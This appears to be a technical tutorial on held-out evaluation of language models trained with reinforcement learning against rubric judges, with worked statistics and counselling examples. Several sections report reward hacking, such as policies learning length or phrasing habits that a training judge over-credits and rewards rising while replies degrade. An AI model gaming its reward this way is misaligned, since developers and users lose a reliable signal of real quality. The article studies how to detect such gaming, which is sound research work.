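# Held-out evaluation: testing whether a trained behaviour generalises beyond its training reward

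## What a training reward is and what can be held out from it

Held-out evaluation tests a trained model on material that was not used in its training. In most of machine learning, developers train a model on some of the examples in a dataset and measure its accuracy on the rest. Language models trained with reinforcement learning need a broader test because they can adapt to quirks in the training examples, in the procedure that scores their answers, and in the second model that sometimes talks with them during training.

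In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is the *policy*, the score is the *training reward*, and the model or program that computes the score is the *training judge*. The algorithm works to raise the reward, so a higher reward at the end of training is not enough to show that the policy has become better at the job.

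For a maths problem, the training judge can be a short program that compares the final answer with the correct one. Counselling has no answer key, and two good counsellors may reply differently to the same client. In such fields, developers often use a language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, presents this approach as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer.

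### How scores change the policy

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions using rubric scores as the reward. For each question, a stronger language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each by importance. In one version of the method, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Suppose a counselling rubric has three criteria: the reply asks about thoughts of suicide (essential), reflects the client's feeling before giving advice (important), and proposes a task for the week (optional). A reply that meets only the first and last gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

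A common next step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*). GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. If all the answers earn the same reward, every value is zero and the group contributes no signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. The calculation ignores why rewards differ, so if a judge gives extra credit to long replies, training reinforces length just as it reinforces skill.

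In counselling the unit to score is usually a whole conversation. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, had the policy play a therapist and another language model play the client. Such a *simulated client* follows a written profile, and for each profile the policy conducts several complete conversations of ten turns. The judge scores nine skills from a rating scale for cognitive behavioural therapy, each from 0 to 6. The reward rescales each skill to lie between 0 and 1, adds the nine together and subtracts 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety failure. GRPO then updates the policy. These weights are the designers' choice and they have consequences. One extra point on a single skill adds about 0.17, which is more than a safety failure costs. (The rate of safety failures that human raters found fell all the same, from 0.38 to 0.20.)

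Direct Preference Optimization, proposed by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair. The update makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. No separate model computes a reward, so the labels take the place of the training judge, and an independent test needs judgements from a different source than the labels.

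### Five things to hold out

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and the judges used in training do the same job, since both grade a model's output. Gehrmann still advises against using one in place of the other, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An evaluator therefore has to change at least one of five things between training and test.

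Evaluators can hold out items, such as prompts or client profiles, to test whether the gain extends beyond the cases on which the policy practised. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. The team split its prompts by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to conduct the first interview with a psychiatric patient. The team generated about 50,000 patient scenarios and discarded, among others, those whose wording closely matched a test scenario. Such a filter removes near-copies, but a test scenario can still share its structure with thousands of training scenarios.

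The judge can be held out from training. Having a different judge score the same responses against the same rubric shows how far the gain depends on who does the marking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) centres on this comparison. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to track. One model served as the training judge, and a panel of three models from different developers marked the same answers again. The panel's scores were never used to train the policy. The prompts, answers and rubric stayed fixed, so any gap between the two rewards came from the judges. A held-out judge can also be a person. Ouyang and colleagues recruited labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did.

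An evaluation can hold out the criteria or the measure used in training. A second judge with the same rubric will overlook whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also used *rubric-free judging*, in which judges compare responses without seeing the training rubric, to test whether answers improved by unwritten standards. A different measure can serve the same purpose. Gunjal and colleagues trained on open-ended answers and then tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

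*The conversation partner.* In dialogue, the simulated client is part of what the policy trained on. If the simulator disclosed a suicide plan after any sympathetic phrase, the policy would learn to say the phrase but learn little about careful questioning. Replacing the simulator tests whether the skill still works with a client who reacts differently. Schmidgall and colleagues, for example, had 32 psychiatrists play the patients.

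An evaluator can hold out the skill or task itself, testing the policy on work that training never rewarded to see whether a more general ability has grown. The reinforcement stage in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese set for which that stage had no training questions. The gain extended to CMATH, though GSM8K and CMATH are similar tasks because both are maths.

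Most real evaluations hold out some of these and keep others the same. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The conversations and criteria were new, but GPT-4o-mini was again the judge, so the test doesn't rule out that the model had adapted to that particular judge. By contrast, when psychiatrists play the patients and other psychiatrists grade the transcripts on a clinical scale, the partner, the judge and the measure all change together. A gain that persists under these conditions is strong evidence of improvement, but if the gain shrinks, any of the three changes could be the reason. Separating these causes requires intermediate tests, such as having the automated judge grade the conversations with psychiatrists.

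### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A developer trains a counselling model with simulated clients, then scores it and its *base model* (the same model before the training under test) from 0 to 1. In the last three rows, only the judge changes. The rubric and the conversations, which are with new simulated clients, stay the same.

| Test | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
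|---|---|---|---|
| Training clients, training judge | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| New clients, training judge | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| New clients, a different model as judge | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| New clients, clinicians as judges | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The policy scores 0.02 lower with new clients than with training clients. This difference is small enough that it may be noise, and the policy has evidently not just memorised its training cases. But if the same program generated both groups of clients, the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would perform with other kinds of clients.

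Changing the judge lowers the score by 0.16, more than half of the remaining gain. Since the conversations are the same, the most likely explanation is that the policy acquired habits that the training judge rewards and the other judge does not. A uniformly harsher scale would not explain the drop, because it would also have lowered the base model's score, which stayed at 0.40. The second judge could still be harsher only near the top of the scale. If it rarely gives more than 0.55, a real improvement would look small. The developer can check this by having both judges score some transcripts from experienced counsellors. If the second judge gives those 0.80, it could have scored the policy higher too. The second judge may also be worse at recognising good counselling, since the disagreement alone does not show which judge is right.

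The clinicians' score is another 0.07 lower than the second judge's. Clinicians may have noticed something that both language models missed, such as the same empathic formula in every reply. They may also keep to the middle of the scale out of caution. Clinicians' time is expensive, so the sample is probably small. If they scored 30 clients, each in conversation with both models, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.02 to 0.12. That range includes both zero and the second judge's figure.

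Schmidgall and colleagues report a real example of changing the judge. With a judge from the model family that had supplied the training reward, their trained agent scored 0.564 and its base model 0.294. With a judge from another developer, the scores were 0.443 and 0.278. The gain shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 while the base model's score barely changed, so the second judge being harsher overall explains little of the loss.

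### Why the base model needs the same prompt and tools

A trained model's score means little without the base model's score. Human raters gave the therapist model trained by Huang and colleagues an average of 0.57 for its skills, which would look mediocre on its own but is well above the base model's 0.15.

The starting score depends heavily on instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A better prompt alone therefore provided some of the apparent benefit of training. If a developer gives the trained counselling model a page of clinical instructions and the base model a single line, the difference in their scores reflects both the instructions and the training. Tools raise the same problem, because a structured form for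 recording a diagnosis can improve the diagnosis by itself.

Schmidgall and colleagues therefore gave both models the same detailed system prompt, the same tools and the same reasoning budget. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the whole training procedure, but it does not show whether that effect came from practice in conversation or merely from exposure to what the rubric rewards. They suggest training on the rubric without interaction as a comparison for future studies.

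### Three statistics

Effect sizes and measures of agreement recur in this literature, and the same psychiatric study supplies a figure for each.

The *paired effect size*, d_z, is the mean difference between two models' scores on the same items, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. On a clinical scale from 1 to 5, the trained agent scored an average of 0.73 points higher than its base model. The d_z was 0.77, so the standard deviation of the differences was about 0.95. A small gain can have a larger d_z than a big one if it is consistent enough across items.

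*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how similarly two judges order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The rank correlation between the automated judge and the psychiatrists was 0.58 on the trained agent's transcripts. Subtracting 0.2 from every score one judge gives leaves ρ unchanged, so ρ can't show whether one judge is uniformly harsher than the other.

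*Cohen's kappa*, κ, measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. The automated judge and the psychiatrists picked the same winner in 68.3% of 60 pairs, against 72.2% expected by chance, so κ was −0.14. Chance agreement was high because both usually favoured the trained agent, the automated judge in 55 pairs and the psychiatrists in 46. Two judges can therefore agree on which model is better overall but agree no more than chance would predict on the cases in which it is better.

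## Why a score becomes weaker evidence once a model is trained on it

A judge that grades ordinary replies fairly well can grade a model's replies poorly once that model has trained on its scores. The score may rise more than the skill does. Behaviour may also change, for better or worse, while the score stays the same.

The inflated score is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from 1990s writing on audit and accountability. A simple model of scoring goes further than the law by showing how much of a measured gain is real.

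### A score as quality plus error

Write the score S of a reply as its true quality Q plus an error E:

S = Q + E

The error includes undeserved points for length, a dislike of blunt wording, and plain inconsistency. Suppose Q and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Replies with a particular score s then have an average quality of

mean(Q) + (s − mean(S)) × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

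where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, which equals the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Since E is independent of Q, the covariance is var(Q) and the variance of S is the sum of the two variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a full proof.

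Suppose a base model's replies have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's errors average 0, also with a standard deviation of 10. Because the variances are equal, the fraction of the extra score that reflects real quality is one half on average, so replies that score 70 have an average quality of 60. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, the fraction would be 0.8 and the average quality of those replies would be 66. With a standard deviation of 20, the figures would be 0.2 and 54.

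The simplest way to optimise a score is *best-of-n* sampling, where the model writes n replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the equal-variance case, the best of 16 replies has an average score of about 75 but an average quality of only 62.5. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but unlike best-of-n, it isn't limited to picking from what the base model writes, and can make the model often give replies that the base model would almost never produce.

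A held-out judge whose errors are independent of the training judge's would give those winning replies an average of 62.5, because it would not be especially likely to overrate the same replies. The gap between the two judges' average scores would then show how much of the gain came from the training judge's errors. Several later experiments measure this gap.

A judge's scoring errors do harm when they differ between replies. If the judge instead gives every reply 10 points too many, the ranking stays the same and selection still finds the best replies, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

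If the terms are independent and normal, stronger selection always improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. The model therefore can't explain cases where quality falls as the score rises.

### Rare large errors

If a judge's errors follow a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires some real quality as well. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where a judge's errors have such a tail and true quality has a much lighter one. As the required score rises, the average quality of the replies that reach it falls back to the average for all replies.

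As a simplified example, suppose quality has the same distribution as before and the error is zero except in one reply in 1,000, where an odd phrase earns 100 undeserved points. The variance of this error is only about 10, against 100 for quality. Under the formula for normal terms, 91% of any gain would therefore be real, and a reply that scores 150 would have an expected quality of about 141. But its expected quality is 50, because it is almost certainly an average reply with the odd phrase. Without the phrase, its quality would have to be ten standard deviations above average, which practically never happens.

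Developers rely on the penalty for drifting from the reference model to limit such damage. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / b(x) )

Here p(x) is the trained policy's probability of producing reply x, b(x) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all possible replies. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. If the reference model produces each of two replies half the time and the policy produces the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 *nats*, the unit when the logarithms are natural.

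Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average score while barely diverging from the base model and producing no better replies. Suppose one in a million of the base model's replies is scored 10,000 points too high. A policy that produces such a reply once in 1,000 gains about 10 points on average with a divergence of 0.006 nats, and its other replies are no better than before. In the equal-variance normal case, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of at least 0.25 nats, and half of the gain reflects better quality.

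To test whether real judges have this flaw, Kwa and colleagues examined two open *reward models*, models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for texts with extreme scores found none that a policy could easily exploit. The evidence suggests light tails, although the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence of how the errors are distributed. A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, but a phrase can still earn full marks undeservedly.

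With light tails and independent errors, quality should keep rising as optimisation continues. Because Gao and colleagues measured a decline, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the judge scores replies accurately when their quality is far from average and erratically when it is near average. The judge's errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to near-average replies whose errors happen to be large and positive. Gao and colleagues offer a more everyday possibility. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths a reward model was trained on, and the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

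### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the decline requires many quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In the terms used here, the proxy was the training judge and the gold model was the held-out judge.

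As optimisation increased, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 sampled answers, and it still fitted when they sampled up to 60,000.

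For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). Take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n (strictly an upper bound, as Wahi notes), which gives the number of answers for each row:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
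| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Sampling 22,000 answers gives the same gold score as sampling 6. In the experiments, the proxy's score grew roughly in proportion to d, so it would be about three times as high with 22,000 answers as with 6. Someone who saw only the proxy's score would conclude that the extra sampling had worked very well.

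By the same calculation, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so KL figures for the two methods are not directly comparable. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold score rose less for the 6-billion-parameter policy than for the 1.2-billion one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

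The experiment used GPT-3 models and one set of instruction-following prompts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, reports that Direct Preference Optimization degrades similarly when the policy moves too far from its starting point.

### How the amount of comparison data changes the curve

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

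√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, so the data cannot support anything better than picking the best of them. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). The divergence K sets a separate limit, and the lower of the two applies. A developer should therefore increase K in proportion to log M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, which justifies only about twice the divergence.

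Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Gains clearly grow very slowly with data, but the exact form is less certain, since a curve in log M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, and did not train a policy or use human preferences.

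### Finding the peak for a real judge

The gold model is itself only a model, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows one of its mistakes. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the best of 30,000, which described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for "A sponge". A decline in the gold score shows that the two models' scores have diverged. It does not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want, and it would not reveal a flaw that both models share.

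The curves also cannot be used to locate the peak in advance, because fitting a and b requires gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as optimisation increases. Their method for finding the best stopping point requires a sample of replies with both true quality scores and the judge's scores. For a counselling model, the true scores would have to come from clinicians or some stand-in for them.

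Held-out evaluation is needed even when a score agrees well with true quality on ordinary replies. In one simulation, Khalaf and colleagues made the score match true quality except among the top-scoring replies, where higher scores meant lower quality. Suppose the mismatch covers the top 5% of replies. Among 50 random replies, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in that group, and best-of-n will then choose from it because it picks the highest-scoring reply. A judge can therefore agree with clinicians on 95% of a base model's replies and still mislead on nearly all the replies that optimisation selects.

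### When behaviour changes and the score does not

A score can also stay flat while quality changes, if the error in S = Q + E changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

One cause is a *ceiling*, where the model already scores close to the maximum before training. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained models for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that works with a client's mixed feelings about change. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 for keeping the conversation on the change the client was considering. One base model already averaged 2.92, so training could add at most 0.08. The trained versions' scores stayed within the base model's margin of error even though their replies had visibly changed. When the judge compared replies side by side, the version trained against confrontation won only 40% of the time on this criterion, though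 it won most of the time on attunement to the client. The ceiling hid this loss, probably because a reply can become less persistent and still fit the description of a 3.

Another cause is a *missing criterion*. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to reflecting feelings, asking open questions, summarising and agreeing on a next step. The base model and the trained model each meet three of the four on average, so both score 0.75. But the base model makes a false claim about medication in 2 of 100 conversations, and the trained model does so in 20 of 100. The score is unchanged because no criterion covers accuracy. Scoring more conversations would only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise. Wahi counts omissions like this as errors in the score, alongside wrong judgements on the criteria in the rubric.

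The scale may also be too coarse. If a judge rounds to whole marks from 1 to 5, an improvement from 3.6 to 4.4 leaves the mark at 4, while a much smaller one from 3.4 to 3.6 raises it from 3 to 4. Averaging over many replies helps if their quality varies widely, because some will cross a boundary, but it helps little if most fall within the same band. Criteria that a judge marks only as met or not met are the coarsest. For example, "That sounds hard" and a precise account of why a client feels ashamed might both count as reflecting the client's feelings. Finer marks work only if the judge can apply them consistently. Otherwise, side-by-side comparison is often a better way to detect a small change, as it was for Chen and colleagues.

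Finally, a gain can cancel a loss in an average. Suppose the base model averages 3.0 out of 5 across 50 talkative clients and 50 withdrawn ones. After training, the policy asks more questions, and its score rises by 0.5 with every talkative client and falls by 0.5 with every withdrawn one, so the overall average is still 3.0. A gain in empathy can likewise offset a loss in structure when scores are averaged across skills. Separate averages for each skill and type of client reveal the change if the evaluator has thought of the right groups. The score differences for individual clients can reveal it without any grouping. In this example, the mean difference and d_z are both zero, but the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5. If two runs of the base model with the same client usually differ by only 0.1, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

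## Testing on new items with the same judge

The most common check on a trained model uses the training judge to score it on new items, which may be prompts or client profiles. Developers already have the judge running, so the test requires little more than the new items.

A gain on the training items can come from better replies (q), from habits that the judge over-credits (h) and from answers memorised for those particular items (m). Memorised answers don't help with new items, so

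gain on training items = q + h + m

gain on new items = q + h

Subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of m, because a real skill may not fully carry over. The test cannot separate q from h. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any reply that opens by naming the client's feeling. A policy that learns to open every reply this way gets the extra 0.1 with new clients as well as old ones.

Training on the test items can inflate a score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six full benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Testing on new problems would remove whatever part of that difference came from recalling the test items.

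### A large gain under one judge

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on this check in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. A language model generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, received only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The team used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

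On the test questions, the base model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a version fine-tuned on example answers earned 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO earned 71.7%. Validation reward followed training reward throughout the run, which is good evidence that m was small.

The size of h remains unknown. Bhattarai and colleagues state that they have no data on how well their judge agrees with humans or with other judges, and that the held-out reward does not rule out hacking specific to their judge. They took precautions, such as giving zero reward when the judge's output was malformed. They also calculate that averaging M equally weighted criteria divides the variance of the judge's independent errors by M, but note that systematic errors do not average away. Such an error is possible here because each criterion came with a list of expected keywords, so an answer dense with technical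 terms might earn undeserved credit on any question, whether or not it was used in training.

The team also tested the policy on four benchmarks scored against answer keys instead of by the judge. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real. But the base model's GPQA scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so part of the GPQA gain could come from following the answer format better. The results also come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals. They cannot show how much of the 45.6-point rise in rubric reward reflects better answers.

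### Testing the judge on new items

A judge that developers train themselves can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot trained for empathetic conversation. Its empathy judge reads a conversation and decides which of two replies suits the user better. In the familiar test set, the conversations and preferences came from the same annotators as the judge's training data. In the unfamiliar set, Kimi-K2, another developer's model, wrote the replies. A judge saw each pair of replies in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times.

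| Judge | Familiar data | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 76.54% | 50.56% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as judge | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as judge | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.83% | 91.97% |

The trained 32-billion-parameter judge scored 24 points lower on the unfamiliar set than on the familiar one. Overfitting explains little of this gap, which was already 21 points before training. Training added 15.7 points on familiar data and 12.4 on unfamiliar data, so most of the improvement carried over. A judge that gets three in ten unfamiliar pairs wrong is still a risky source of reward, because a policy's replies become less familiar to the judge as training changes them.

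Zhang and colleagues also report a problem that showed up on held-out items but not in the reward. They rewarded correct verdicts in proportion to the quality of the reasoning behind them. When they instead rewarded the verdict alone, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy on held-out validation items then fell. They measured accuracy at choosing between replies, so the run appears to have trained the judge and not the chatbot.

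After fine-tuning on the same preference data, WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each reply a single number, scored 98.00% on the familiar set and 78.29% on the unfamiliar one. (It was not tested with the replies in both orders, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the other judges'.) But a policy trained on WorldPM's scores soon learned to write longer and longer replies, until they reached the maximum length. The team traced this to the preference data, in which the better replies were usually longer. Held-out pairs from the same source probably shared that pattern, in which case a judge that relied on length would have done well on them.

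### Building the test items

Evaluators should split the data by client or source document. Suppose a dataset contains 20 lines of conversation from each of 200 clients, and a developer puts a random tenth of the lines in the test set. Almost every test line will come from a client whose history also appears in the training set, so a policy that remembers the history will appear to generalise to new clients. Putting all the lines from 20 clients in the test set, and none in the training set, prevents this. Bhattarai and colleagues split their questions at random, and their method could produce several questions from one document, so some passages may have supplied both training and test questions.

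Near-duplicates are harder to remove. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for *semantic duplicates*, which are training items that differ from a test item in wording but would teach a model how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems they checked from the programming competition site CodeForces. The standard filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

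Their own search for duplicates had two steps. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a vector and find the training items closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether each pair was a true duplicate. The second step matters because many close matches are only on the same topic. For client profiles, the model would judge whether two clients have the same problem, concealed fact and condition for revealing that fact, even if their names and jobs differ.

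Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but the model scored near chance there, so that comparison is weak. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score. These experiments show that a large gain on unseen items can be specific to one kind of item, but they used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and code, so the size of the effect in reinforcement learning on dialogue is unknown.

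An evaluator can find out how far a gain extends by grouping test items by their distance from training and measuring the gain in each group, since a single average would hide the differences. For a policy trained on clients with depression, the nearest group would be new clients with depression. Clients with obsessive-compulsive disorder would be further away, and text messages from people in crisis would change the format as well. A gain of 0.28 in the nearest group, 0.20 in the next and 0.03 in the last would suggest that the policy had learned to conduct one kind of session.

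The format of a test can affect its results even when the subject stays the same. Zhang and colleagues first tested models on the last turn of fixed conversations, but found that models could take their style from the earlier turns. They then added live conversations with simulated users to address this.

Ordinary items also rarely contain the situations in which a policy fails badly. Evaluators can write these deliberately, such as a client who answers every question with "fine", one who mentions self-harm only in passing, or one who asks the counsellor to confirm a delusion. They can also collect the policy's own exploits. When Zhang and colleagues used existing language models to reward human-sounding replies, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They used these replies to test new judges. A judge given only the reply classified 90.6% of them correctly, while one also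 given the conversation classified only 31.3% correctly. But the test items were built from one known failure and did not predict a different one. In training, the reply-only judge caused severe reward hacking because the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation, and only the judge given the conversation was usable.

### How many items

A test with too few clients can miss a real improvement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items when two models face the same ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, it is

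n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × var(D) / δ²

where D is the difference between the two models' scores on an item. Since d_z is δ divided by the standard deviation of D, the formula becomes

n ≈ 7.84 / d_z²

| True d_z | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 784 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 32 |

The formula relies on the normal distribution, so very small tests need a couple more items than it gives. In the invented example from the first section, the clinicians' result was a d_z of 0.25 (0.05 divided by 0.2), which requires 126 clients instead of 30.

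On Zhang and colleagues' private test of memory and common sense in conversation, the base model scored 45.45% and Echo-N1 scored 34.55%. These percentages match 25 and 19 correct answers out of 55. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the apparent loss could be chance.

Holding several conversations with each client also helps, because averaging them reduces the random variation between conversations. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Only adding more clients can reduce the effect of variation between clients.

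The n in the formula counts independent items. Twenty scored replies to each of 30 clients give 600 scores, but these aren't independent, because replies to the same client tend to be good or bad together. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger after accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. An evaluator of counselling models can likewise resample each client together with all the replies to that client.

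### How a test set wears out

A held-out test gives an unbiased result only if nobody has used it to make choices about the policy. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model at different stages, and often keep the one with the best held-out score. That score is then likely to be too high, for the same reason that best-of-n sampling picks overrated replies.

If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normal, the one with the highest score will look, on average, about 1.87 standard errors better than it is. With 88 clients, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.107 times the standard deviation of the differences. Selection alone would therefore produce an apparent d_z of 0.2, two-thirds of the effect that a test of this size can reliably detect. In practice, the checkpoints are tested on the same clients and share some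 of their errors. If the errors have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

The simple remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a validation set and then score it once on a separate test set. Bhattarai and colleagues had both sets, but they say only that they chose the checkpoint by "held-out rubric reward", which is also their name for the test score, so they may have used the test set for both. This would make little difference to the result, because each set has about 15,000 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, picking the best of 20 checkpoints would add less than 0.005 to a rise of 0.456.

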